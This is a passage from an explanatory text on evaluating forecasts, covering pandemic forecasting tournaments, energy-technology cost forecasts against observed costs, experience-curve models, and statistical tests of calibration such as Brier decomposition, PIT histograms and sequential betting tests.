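The pandemic had just begun, which made the year unusually hard to forecast. In the first tournament, errors averaged 3.2 times the typical pre-pandemic month-to-month change for the first six months and 2.6 times for the last six. Many measures jumped early in the pandemic and then drifted back towards their old levels, while many teams had kept their forecasts close to the most recent figures. Because this common shock came at the start, forecasts for the nearer months were no more accurate than those for later months.

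New data helped more. Teams that entered both tournaments forecast the period from November 2020 to April 2021 twice, and their average error fell from 2.5 to 2.0 on the same scale. But teams that updated their earlier forecasts did no better in November than teams entering for the first time, so earlier practice seems to have added little.

About half the teams relied only on theory or intuition, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of teams that used historical data. Simpler statistical models were more accurate than complex ones. Teams with members who had published on the subject were slightly more accurate, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

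## Technology forecasts compared with what happened

Forecasts of the cost of solar panels and wind farms are easier to check than most predictions about technology, because researchers record what buyers pay every year. Energy planners have collected many of these forecasts, some from experts and some from statistical models. Enough of the target dates have passed to compare both kinds with actual costs.

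### Experts and models on the costs of 2019

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) provides the main comparison. Its expert forecasts came from *elicitations*, structured surveys in which specialists estimate a future cost and state their uncertainty. The accompanying database holds 25 sets of elicitation data, collected between 2007 and 2016.

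Meng and colleagues could check forecasts against 2019 costs for only six technologies: nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, lists them. For the same technologies, the researchers used four statistical models to produce forecasts from various past years. Some models predict cost from the passage of time and others from how much of the technology the world has installed.

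The researchers compared each forecast's 90% range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, with the actual cost in 2019. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC, an Italian climate research centre, reports in its summary *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the models' medians were also closer to the observed cost for five of the six technologies.

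But experts and models both underestimated progress in five of the six technologies, with median forecasts higher than the actual 2019 costs. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. That would be a shock common to several technologies.

Meng and colleagues also collected forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, and the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. This can't yet count against the experts, since a narrow range is better if it contains the outcome, but the 2019 results make overconfidence seem more likely. Those results are consistent with *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021), which reports that retrospective reviews often find experts seriously overconfident about future technology.

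A forecast can miss the outcome because its median is biased or because its range is too narrow, and the miss alone doesn't show which. Suppose a technology ends up costing 60. A forecast with a median of 100 and a range of 80 to 120 misses that cost, while one with the same median and a range of 50 to 200 includes it. The models' better coverage could therefore come partly from wider ranges and partly from better medians.

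### How much six technologies can show

According to CMCC, the researchers caution that they could test only a few technologies, that some expert forecasts did include the observed cost, and that the results come from one period and from technologies whose costs are correlated. They do not conclude that models beat experts in general.

With only six technologies, it would take a large number of misses to suggest that the forecasts were poorly calibrated. If the technologies were independent and every 90% range was perfectly calibrated, at least one outcome would still fall outside its range 47% of the time, and at least three would do so less than 2% of the time. The evidence of bias is even weaker. If each median were equally likely to be too high or too low, five or more of the six would be too high about 11% of the time.

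The technologies are not independent either. A government that subsidises clean electricity may speed up both solar and wind power, and the two kinds of electrolysis cell presumably share many customers.

### How a model builds its range

The time-based models use a general form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by about the same percentage every year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, add a random shock to each year's change and assume that the shocks accumulate. A year of unexpectedly fast progress therefore lowers the forecast cost for all later years. Many earlier studies fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treated departures from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond found that letting shocks accumulate gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

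The width of the range depends on three numbers. *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, *m* is the number of past yearly changes in the data, and *τ* is the horizon in years. The expected squared error of the forecast, also on the logarithmic scale, is:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term covers future shocks, which add K² to the variance each year. The second covers the error in the estimated trend. This trend is an average of *m* yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m, and extending it over *τ* years multiplies that variance by τ².

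A hypothetical technology costs 100 today and has become 10% cheaper a year on average for 20 years, about the rate that Farmer and Lafond report for solar modules since 1980. The central forecast for its cost in ten years is 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35. If *K* is 0.10, the expected squared error is 0.01 × (10 + 100/20) = 0.15, which gives a standard deviation of 0.39. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either way on the logarithmic scale. Dividing and multiplying the forecast by 1.89 gives a range of 18 to 66.

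With only five past changes instead of 20, the same calculation gives 14 to 86. The central forecast has not moved, but the model now allows for the possibility that those five years were unusually good or bad. (Both ranges treat *K* as known. Estimating it from the same few changes would widen them further.)

Deployment-based models use Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft production and holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) derives a matching formula for the error. The formula replaces τ²/m with the square of the total future growth in cumulative production, divided by the sum of the squares of past yearly growth. Growth is measured as the change in the logarithm of cumulative production.

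Suppose cumulative production of the invented technology has doubled every two years, so each doubling has cut the cost by 19%. The forecast for ten years ahead now depends on what happens to production:

| Future production | Doublings in ten years | Central forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every four years | 2.5 | 59 | 34 to 103 |
| Doubles every two years, as before | 5 | 35 | 18 to 66 |
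| Doubles every year | 10 | 12 | 5 to 30 |

If production keeps growing at its old rate, the two models give the same forecast and range. Production of many technologies has grown smoothly, which is why Lafond and colleagues found that the two models tend to perform similarly. An older paper, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), compared six such laws on 62 technologies and ranked Wright's law first.

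Each range in the table also assumes that the forecaster knows how fast production will grow. Lafond and colleagues tested the model using the actual later production figures. This is reasonable for estimating how a planned expansion would affect costs, but it makes the task easier than the one facing an expert in 2010, who had to guess how many solar panels the world would install. Time-based models do not use this future information.

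Even the past rate of learning is uncertain. Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*, reproduce a survey of 13 studies of solar power in which the estimated cost reduction per doubling ranged from 10% to 47%. Over five doublings, a cost of 100 would fall to 59 at the lower rate and to 4 at the higher rate. The estimates depend on which years, regions and prices a study uses.

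### Testing the ranges on past data

Both teams tested their formulas by *hindcasting*. They fitted the model to the data available at some point in the past and compared its forecasts with the later costs. Lafond and colleagues usually fitted the model to just five yearly changes, which gave them as many forecasts as possible from short records. They then divided each error by the standard deviation that the formula predicted, much as Shlyakhter did with physical measurements, so that they could combine stable and volatile technologies in one test.

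The simple formula predicted errors that were too small. In practice, a year of fast progress tends to be followed by another, so shocks cancel less than they would if they were independent. Both teams added this tendency to their models, which widened the ranges enough to match the observed errors. Farmer and Lafond also cite several studies in which ranges based on how well a model fits its own past data were too narrow. This is a reason to base ranges on errors from forecasting data not used to fit the model.

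Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, report that roughly 6,000 hindcasts for 50 technologies had errors close to those the theory predicted, at all horizons up to 20 years. This evidence covers far more technologies than the comparison with experts, which included only six. However, forecasts for one technology from successive years overlap, so they are not independent. Lafond and colleagues allowed for this by simulating many artificial data sets with the same structure.

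The choice of technologies may matter more. A cost record takes years of sales to assemble, so products that failed early are probably missing from the data. Way and colleagues write that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation, and they apply Wright's law only to the few that improve. The formula leaves out the uncertainty of deciding early on whether a technology belongs to that group.

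### Solar projections that agreed and missed

One set of forecasts for the cost of solar power was close together but far from the outcome. In a comparison project, nine teams with large models of the energy system and the economy produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Way and colleagues report that the actual rate was 15%.

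A system that cost 100 in 2010 would have cost 77 in 2020 if its cost had fallen at the average projected rate, 54 at 6% a year, and 20 at the actual rate of 15% a year. The actual rate was 12.4 percentage points above the average projection, while none of the 2,905 projections was more than 3.4 points above that average.

The modellers intend these outputs as projections, not forecasts. Each assumes a climate policy, so the spread partly reflects differences between policies rather than disagreement between the teams. That makes the small spread more striking, since even the projections with the most ambitious policies and the fastest innovation were too pessimistic.

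Way and colleagues trace the problem to assumptions built into the models. Many of the models set a minimum cost for solar power, and actual costs repeatedly fell below such minimums. Many also limited how fast solar power could spread. When several teams make the same assumption, the error it causes does not show up as disagreement. A forecast of 2020 solar costs published in 2010 using Wright's law was far more accurate than any of the teams' projections. That forecast is better evidence than a hindcast, because nobody could have adjusted the method after seeing the result, but it is a single success with a technology that had improved steadily for decades.

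Battery prices also fell faster than projected. The trade publication pv magazine reports that lithium-ion prices fell to around $175 per kilowatt-hour by 2020, when the most optimistic projections still put them at around $250. A 2025 data set, *Clean technology cost projections*, cites recent studies that still find many projections too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

Forecasters have been too optimistic about some technologies. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three, according to work that Farmer and Lafond cite. Gambhir and colleagues conclude that forecasts in the 2010s overestimated cost reductions for nuclear power and underestimated them for offshore wind. They suggest that the forecasters paid too little attention to some of the processes behind innovation, such as policies that create a market.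 Most elicitations, for instance, have asked experts how costs would respond to different levels of research funding, although growing deployment also has a large effect on costs. If a survey asks every expert about the same cause, their answers may agree partly because they all leave out the other causes.

Geothermal power may provide the next test. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt, 2026) uses cost data from 206 plants to estimate that the cost of conventional geothermal power has risen by about 20% with each doubling of capacity (90% interval 2.6% to 41.2%). A 2024 International Energy Agency report, based on expert elicitation, projects cost reductions of up to 80% by 2035. The two findings do not directly conflict, because much of the hope for cheaper geothermal power depends on new drilling methods with little history.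 Mueller and colleagues also interviewed 51 experts and concluded that these methods are unlikely to bring the rapid global cost declines seen in other renewables.

### Wind experts in 2015 and 2020

The comparisons so far measure bias and the width of ranges, and the solar projections also show agreement. None tracks both expert disagreement and consensus error as the target date approaches. The hindcasts track error at horizons of 1 to 20 years but involve no experts. Meng and colleagues used elicitations from different years with a common target date of 2019, but any fall in error between an early elicitation and a late one could be due to a different panel or different questions as easily as to a shorter horizon.

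Similar groups of wind-power experts answered similar questions in two surveys, in 2015 and 2020. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory involved in the surveys, reports that by 2020 the costs of both onshore and offshore wind had fallen below even the experts' low estimates from 2015, to which they had given a 10% probability. These two misses are a weak test because they were in the same direction and the same industry, but they match the pattern in the other energy forecasts.

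A model that extended the past trend would also have underestimated the fall in onshore wind costs between 2015 and 2020. Berkeley Lab estimates that costs fell by 35 to 46% per doubling of capacity in that period, two to four times the long-run rate, and calls this a historical anomaly.

In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, the 2020 experts forecast costs for 2050 that were about 50% lower than those forecast in 2015. The actual 2050 cost is unknown, but the revision already sets a minimum for the larger of the two errors. If the central forecast fell from 100 to 50, at least one of the two forecasts will miss by 25 or more. Readers can compare this minimum with the disagreement among the 2015 experts long before 2050. If those experts had been within a few points of each other, their agreement would already look misleading, unless the 2020 forecast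 turns out to be the wrong one.

A revision of that size means that a calibrated range for 2050, stated in 2015, should have allowed for changes about that large. It is not proof of poor judgment in 2015, because by 2020 the experts had five more years of data, and those years were exceptional.

### Checking large technology Delphis

Cost forecasts cover technologies that already have a price. For technologies that do not exist yet, organisers often ask a panel when something will happen, and many use the Delphi procedure of repeated anonymous questionnaires. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of methods for forecasting new health technologies, reports that Japan has run a national survey of future technologies every five years since 1971. It also mentions that British Telecommunications published calendars of expected technologies in 1997 and 2005.

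Evaluators usually check such a survey by calculating the share of its topics that have come true. That share depends heavily on how they treat topics that have come only partly true. If 30 of 100 topics have fully happened, 40 have partly happened and 30 have not happened at all, the share is 30% when partly realised topics count as misses, 70% when they count as hits, and 50% when each counts as half. Publishing the number of topics in each category lets readers apply their own rule.

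"Partly" can also mean several things. Widespread use of a household robot that cleans and cooks might be graded partly true because such a robot exists but few people own one, or because many people own a robot that only cleans. In the first case the panel misjudged how fast the product would spread, and in the second it misjudged what engineers could build. Graders can reduce this ambiguity by splitting each topic into elements and writing down what would satisfy each one before they look at the panel's dates.

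Lists of promising inventions are also hard to assess. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reviewed the breakthroughs that *MIT Technology Review* had predicted and judged the forecasts poor. But such lists give no probabilities, so any verdict depends on what the evaluator counts as success.

A high share of realised topics doesn't mean the dates were accurate. If the panel expected a technology in 1985 and it arrived in 2005, an evaluator working in 2010 would count it as realised, although the forecast was 20 years out. The share can only rise as evaluators wait longer. Measuring the error in years avoids this, but leaving out topics that haven't happened yet discards many of the worst forecasts.

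Forecasts may be both closer together and more accurate for some topics simply because the events are expected sooner, which makes them easier to forecast. Differences in difficulty also affect the earnings data. The evaluator should therefore compare topics with similar expected dates.

Vaguely worded topics create a similar problem. Experts who read a topic differently will give different dates, and graders will more often call the result partly realised. Disagreement would then seem to predict failure even though the vague wording caused both. Repeating the same clearly worded topic in a survey every five years would allow a better test, because an evaluator could track the spread and error of the panel's forecasts from one survey to the next until the technology arrived.

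## Testing calibration when every outcome is known

A calibrated 90% range misses one outcome in ten on average, so a few misses do not show that a forecaster was overconfident. Once every outcome is known, an evaluator can calculate how often a calibrated forecaster would do at least as badly by chance. The method depends on whether the forecasts were intervals, probabilities of yes-or-no events, or whole distributions.

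### Counting hits

Suppose a forecaster gives 20 intervals at 90% confidence and only 14 contain the outcome. If the forecaster is calibrated and the outcomes are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly *k* misses is C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* intervals out of 20. Adding this up for six or more misses gives about 1.1%, so six misses are fairly strong evidence of overconfidence.

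The evidence is much weaker if the outcomes are not independent. Suppose the 20 intervals form 10 pairs, and both intervals in a pair always hit or miss together because they depend on the same event. The record then amounts to 7 hits in 10, and the probability of a result at least that bad rises to 7.0%.

Twenty intervals are too few to show that a forecaster's 90% intervals are too wide. A calibrated forecaster would hit all 20 about 12% of the time, so even a perfect record is unremarkable. The probability of a perfect record falls below 5% only with 29 or more intervals.

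In *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, Pawel and Held (2020) applied several calibration tests to forecasts of 143 repeated experiments from four projects. The simplest model used the original result without adjustment and assumed that the repeat would measure exactly the same effect. Its 95% intervals contained 15 of 18 results in economics (83%) and 26 of 31 in philosophy (84%). Coverage was almost the same, but a calibrated model would have coverage that low or lower 5.8% of the time with 18 studies and only 1.8% of the time with 31.

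In psychology and the social sciences, coverage was only 67 to 70%, and most of the results outside the intervals fell below them. This suggests that the original studies exaggerated their effects, which would centre the intervals too high and cause more results to fall outside them.

### How many intervals a test needs

A test's *power* is its chance of detecting a fault that exists. The table shows the power to detect that 90% intervals contain the outcome only 80% of the time. The evaluator rejects calibration when a calibrated forecaster would have at most a 5% chance of at least as many misses as observed.

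| Independent intervals | Misses needed to reject | Chance of rejecting a calibrated forecaster | Power if true coverage is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1.6% | 10% |
| 20 | 5 | 4.3% | 37% |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5% | 56% |
| 78 | 13 | 4.5% | 81% |
| 100 | 16 | 4.0% | 87% |

An evaluator needs 78 independent intervals for an 80% chance of detecting the fault. With six, the number of technologies in the energy-cost comparison, the test would miss it nine times out of ten. A small study that finds no significant miscalibration is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts were calibrated. Larger faults are easier to detect. If true coverage is 70%, 20 intervals give a 76% chance of detecting the fault.

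### Reliability diagrams and the choice of bins

A single outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was right, so evaluators sort forecasts into bins by stated probability. They then draw a *reliability diagram*, which plots how often the events in each bin happened against the bin's average stated probability. Points close to the diagonal indicate calibration. If events given low probabilities happened more often than stated, and events given high probabilities happened less often, the forecaster's probabilities were too extreme.

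Whether a forecaster appears calibrated can depend on where the bins begin and end. Suppose a forecaster gave ten events a 48% chance and seven happened, and gave ten others a 52% chance and three happened. If two bins meet at 50%, the diagram shows two large errors, because 70% of the events in the lower bin happened and only 30% of those in the upper bin did. If a single bin runs from 40% to 60%, the average stated probability is 50% and half the events happened, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated.

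Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, found that the reliability diagram for 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, changed drastically depending on whether they used 9, 10 or 11 equal bins.

Their solution is *isotonic regression*, which chooses the bins from the data. It assumes only that events with higher stated probabilities do not happen less often than events with lower ones. The procedure sorts the forecasts by stated probability and starts with a separate group for each value. Whenever a group has a higher observed frequency than the next group up, it merges the two, until the frequencies never fall as the stated probability rises. In the invented example, an observed frequency of 70% comes before one of 30%, so the two groups merge into one with a frequency of 50%.

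For one of the Niamey forecasting systems, the procedure merged forecasts from 17% to 38% into one group, in which it rained 12.5% of the time. It merged forecasts from 40% to 81% into another, in which it rained 48.1% of the time. The system's distinctions within those ranges had no detectable value.

Even a calibrated forecaster's curve will stray from the diagonal by chance, so Dimitriadis and colleagues simulate many sets of outcomes in which every stated probability is correct and redraw the curve for each. The middle 90% of the simulated curves form a band around the diagonal, and a real curve that leaves the band suggests miscalibration. The simulations assume independent outcomes, so the band will usually be too narrow if the same shocks affect many of the outcomes.

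### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, combines calibration with other qualities. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three terms. Let *n* be the total number of forecasts and *f* the share of all events that happened. For each stated probability pⱼ, let nⱼ be the number of forecasts that used it and fⱼ the share of those events that happened. Then:

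Brier score = (1/n) Σ nⱼ(fⱼ − pⱼ)² − (1/n) Σ nⱼ(fⱼ − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term is *miscalibration*, the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The second is *discrimination*, which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from events that didn't. Higher discrimination improves the score by lowering it. The third is *uncertainty*, which depends only on the events and equals the score for giving every event the probability *f*.

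Suppose a forecaster gives 50 events a 20% chance, of which 15 happen, and 50 events an 80% chance, of which 35 happen. The observed frequencies are 30% and 70%, so miscalibration is 0.1² = 0.01. Half of the 100 events happen, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04 and uncertainty is 0.25. The Brier score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22.

Chance inflates the miscalibration term. In this example, even a calibrated forecaster would have an average miscalibration of 0.2 × 0.8 / 50, or 0.0032. With only five forecasts at each probability, the average would be 0.032, more than three times this overconfident forecaster's value.

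Murphy's formula is exact only if all the forecasts in a group state the same probability. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this restriction by using isotonic regression to correct the forecasts. Miscalibration is then the amount by which the correction improves the score. Their results for Niamey were:

| Forecasting method | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
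| European weather centre's ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Historical rain frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Ensemble with statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Purely statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The European ensemble distinguished wet days from dry ones better than historical frequencies did, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that its overall score was worse.

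### Spiegelhalter's test

A Brier score of 0.22 could come from an overconfident forecaster or from a calibrated one facing hard questions. In 1986, the statistician David Spiegelhalter devised a test that compares the score with what a calibrated forecaster would expect. Let *p* be a stated probability and *y* the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The sum of the squared gaps splits exactly into two parts:

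Σ(y − p)² = Σ(y − p)(1 − 2p) + Σp(1 − p)

The last sum is the expected total if every stated probability is correct. The sum before it is the excess over that total, which averages zero under calibration. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) warns that equating the Brier score with calibration is a mistake, because the score also includes the last sum. Dividing the excess by its standard deviation gives:

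z = Σ(y − p)(1 − 2p) / √Σ(1 − 2p)²p(1 − p)

If the forecasts are calibrated and there are enough independent ones, *z* approximately follows a standard normal distribution. For the 100 invented forecasts, the total is 22, its expected value is 16 and its standard deviation is 2.4, so *z* is 2.5. Calibrated forecasts would produce a value at least that far from zero about 1.2% of the time. A positive *z* means that the probabilities were too extreme on the whole, and a negative *z* means that they were too close to 50%.

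The test can miss forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. Suppose 5 of the 50 events given a 20% chance had happened, and 35 of the 50 given an 80% chance. Every stated probability would have been 10 points too high, but the errors in the two groups would cancel and *z* would be exactly zero. Comparing the number of events with the sum of the probabilities would reveal the problem, because 40 events would have happened when the forecaster expected 50, a gap of 2.5 standard deviations. Forecasts of exactly 50% add nothing to *z*, because 1 − 2p is then zero.

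Pawel and Held used both checks. In psychology, the simplest model predicted that 55.4 of 73 repeated experiments would produce statistically significant results, but only 24 did. Spiegelhalter's *z* was 10.0.

Metaculus made a similar comparison for its community's forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. Those forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207. When Metaculus simulated outcomes as if every forecast probability were correct, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The data therefore gave no reason to reject calibration, though Metaculus cautions that they do not establish it either.

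### Checking whole distributions

A coverage test treats an outcome just outside the interval and one far outside it as the same miss. If the forecaster stated a whole distribution, the *probability integral transform* (PIT) shows where in that distribution the outcome fell. The evaluator calculates the forecast's cumulative distribution function at the outcome, which gives the probability that the forecast assigned to values up to and including it. If an expert's forecast for a benchmark score was normal with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, an outcome of 80 has a PIT value of 0.977.

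If a forecaster is calibrated, outcomes fall below the forecast's 10% point 10% of the time, below its 20% point 20% of the time, and so on. The PIT values are therefore uniform between 0 and 1, and a histogram of them should be flat. The share of values between 0.05 and 0.95 is the coverage of the central 90% intervals, and the same histogram can be used to check every other interval. An evaluator can also combine forecasts of quantities in different units in one histogram.

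The shape of the histogram suggests what is wrong with the forecasts. The table covers the case where both the forecasts and the outcomes are normally distributed.

| Forecasts | PIT below 0.1 | PIT from 0.4 to 0.6 | PIT above 0.9 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Standard deviation half what it should be | 26% | 10% | 26% | U-shaped |
| Standard deviation twice what it should be | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | Humped |
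| Mean too high by one standard deviation | 39% | 12% | 1.1% | Sloping down |

If the forecasts were too low instead, the histogram would slope up. In Pawel and Held's psychology and social science data, the simplest model's PIT values clustered at the low end, as they would if its predicted effects were too large.

These readings can mislead. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) shows that a U shape can also come from forecasts that are too high in some conditions and too low in others, and that unreliable forecasts can produce a flat histogram. Gneiting and colleagues simulated the meteorologist Thomas Hamill's example of the second problem, in which a master forecaster assigns each task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are always too high, another's always too low and the third's always too wide. Every forecast is wrong,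 but the faults nearly cancel out, so the 90% intervals contained 89.5% of 10,000 outcomes and the histogram looked flat. Separate histograms for each student would have revealed the faults, so evaluators should also check subsets of the forecasts, such as those for one subject or one horizon.

With few forecasts, a histogram is mostly noise. Gneiting and colleagues suggest plotting the cumulative share of PIT values instead, which should follow a straight line from 0 to 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest vertical gap between the plot and that line. With 20 independent forecasts, the gap must exceed about 0.29 to reject calibration at the 5% level, so the test will detect only large faults.

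### Ranking the outcome among experts' answers

Many surveys publish only point forecasts, but evaluators can still sort the outcome together with the forecasts and record its rank. With five forecasts there are six possible ranks, and in the invented benchmark example the outcome of 80 has rank six because it was above every forecast. A *rank histogram* shows how often each rank occurs over many questions. Lorenz and colleagues used the same idea in Zurich when they measured how near the truth lay to the edge of the students' answers.

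Meteorologists use rank histograms to check weather ensembles. If the real weather behaves like one more model run, it is equally likely to take any rank among the runs, and the histogram is flat. With 20 runs, the outcome should fall outside their range in 2 of 21 cases, or 9.5% of the time.

Experts' best guesses can fail this test even if every expert's 90% intervals contain the outcome exactly 90% of the time. In the earlier model of 20 experts, the outcome would fall outside the range of all 20 guesses about 24% of the time at 12 months before the date and 54% at 3 months. The histogram would therefore be strongly U-shaped, and more so near the date.

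A U-shaped rank histogram of best guesses is therefore not evidence that the experts were overconfident. A sloping histogram is more informative about the experts, because it means that outcomes kept falling on the same side of most answers. But one common shock can push many outcomes the same way, so a slope is reliable evidence only if it comes from many independent questions. *Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010) finds that correlations over time and between an ensemble's members also distort the histogram.

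### Testing as results arrive

The tests so far assume that the evaluator fixed the number of forecasts in advance, but outcomes arrive one at a time and people check as they go. Someone who runs a 5% test on all the results so far after each of five equal batches has about a 14% chance of rejecting a calibrated forecaster at least once. If they keep testing forever, they will almost certainly reject the forecaster eventually.

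*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops tests that avoid this problem. The tests work like a series of bets against the forecaster. A sceptic starts with 1 unit of money and bets all the money they have on each new outcome, at odds that are fair if the forecasts are calibrated. The factor by which each bet multiplies the money is called an *e-value*. If the forecasts are calibrated, each e-value averages at most 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. An evaluator can therefore check after every outcome, stop at any time, and reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as the money reaches 20 units.

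Suppose the sceptic suspects that a forecaster's 90% intervals actually cover only 80% of outcomes. Each hit multiplies the sceptic's money by 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, and each miss multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2. If the forecaster is calibrated, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 2 = 1, so the bet is fair. After 14 hits and 6 misses the sceptic has about 12.3 units, which is not enough to reject calibration, although the ordinary binomial test gave a probability of 1.1%. The betting test needs stronger evidence because it lets the sceptic stop at any time.

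A sceptic who suspected 70% coverage would have had 21.6 units, enough to reject. Because the choice of bet can change the result, the evaluator must choose each bet before seeing its outcome. Arnold and colleagues let the bets on PIT values adapt to earlier outcomes, so the sceptic can learn what kind of fault the forecasts have.

Continuous monitoring can also detect faults that cancel out over time. Arnold and colleagues describe a weather forecaster whose predictions are biased one way for six months and the opposite way for the next six. The histogram for the full year could look flat, but the sceptic could profit from the first bias before the second appears.

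In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) applied these tests to statistical models of inflation in the US, the euro area and Switzerland. Simple models, such as one that forecasts no change in inflation with normally distributed errors, were generally well calibrated. A family of more complex models was overconfident and failed in distinct episodes, including the global financial crisis in the US and the post-pandemic surge in euro-area inflation. Tests on the full sample often missed such episodes.

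Longer horizons need a stricter threshold, because successive forecasts overlap. An evaluator can split monthly forecasts made 12 months ahead into 12 sequences, each with one forecast a year, and bet on each sequence separately. Grob and colleagues average the highest amount each sequence has reached so far. To reject calibration at the 5% level, this average must reach 20 × e × ln 12, or about 135, instead of 20.

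### Calibration without knowledge, and knowledge without calibration

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% on wet days and 0% on dry days. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the second, an extreme version of the climate forecaster described earlier, is useless for planning. The Brier score distinguishes them, with 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

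A forecaster can guarantee calibration without knowing anything about the subject. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a procedure using only past forecasts and outcomes, with some randomisation, will be calibrated in the long run whatever the outcomes are. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A good score doesn't prove calibration, because a well-informed forecaster can score well despite some miscalibration. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated forecasts of when 10,000 products would fail. Each product's lifetime was the sum of three random stages with average lengths of three, two and one months.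 The forecasters differed in how many stage lengths they knew in advance, and one of them misjudged the last stage. The score is the continuous ranked probability score, a proper rule that extends the absolute error to whole distributions, with lower scores being better.

| What the forecaster knew | Calibrated? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No stages | Yes | 1.374 |
| The first stage | Yes | 0.949 |
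| The first two stages | Yes | 0.495 |
| The first two stages, but expected the last to be half as long as it was | No | 0.576 |

The pessimist in the last row easily beat the two calibrated forecasters who knew less, even though the pessimist's 90% intervals would contain only about 75% of the failure times. An improper scoring rule can be misleading. Taggart and colleagues tried one that simply rewards a high forecast density at the outcome, and it ranked the pessimist first.

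The same thing happens with real forecasts. For the social science replications, Pawel and Held also examined markets in which researchers bet on which results would replicate. The markets had a Brier score of 0.114, far better than the 0.272 of the best statistical model, and gave every successful replication a higher probability than any failed one. But Spiegelhalter's *z* was −2.0, which is weak evidence that the market probabilities were too close to 50%. Averages of probabilities from partly informed people tend to have this fault.

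This miscalibration is easier to correct than a lack of knowledge. If it rained on only 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, a user can read the next 70% as 40%. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast with the frequency observed after the same forecast in the past will, in the long run, lower the Brier score by the whole miscalibration term. For the forecaster in the earlier example who said 20% and 80%, that would cut the score from 0.22 to 0.21. It would not help the forecaster who says 50% every day.

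## Testing calibration when some outcomes are unknown

Evaluators can check forecasts before every outcome is known, but they first have to establish why each unknown outcome is missing, because different reasons call for different assumptions.

| Why the outcome is missing | Example | What the evaluator knows |
|---|---|---|
| The event has not happened by the evaluation date | No drug for a certain disease has reached the market yet | The date, if there ever is one, is later than the evaluation date |
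| Someone stopped tracking the case | A benchmark's maintainers closed its leaderboard in March | The event had not happened by March |
| Reports arrive only at intervals | A yearly survey found no hospital using a device in 2024 and several using it in 2025 | The date lies between the two surveys |
| The organisers cancelled the question or could not agree on the answer | Judges dispute whether a product met the wording | Nothing about the answer |

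An event date is *right-censored* when it is known only to be later than the last date observed. Most methods for handling such dates come from medicine, where they are common because some patients are still alive when a study ends and others move away before it ends.

### Why resolved questions mislead

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening within two years. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, and the events that do happen are spread evenly over the period. After one year, 15 events have happened and the evaluator can mark those questions "yes". The evaluator can't mark any of the other 85 "no", because each event still has a year in which to happen.

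All the resolved questions therefore have the answer "yes", against a forecast of 30%. The forecasts' Brier score on these questions is 0.49, while a calibrated forecaster who says 30% should expect 0.21. Counting the 85 open questions as "no" is also wrong, because it gives a "yes" rate of 15% and makes the forecasts look twice as high as they should be.

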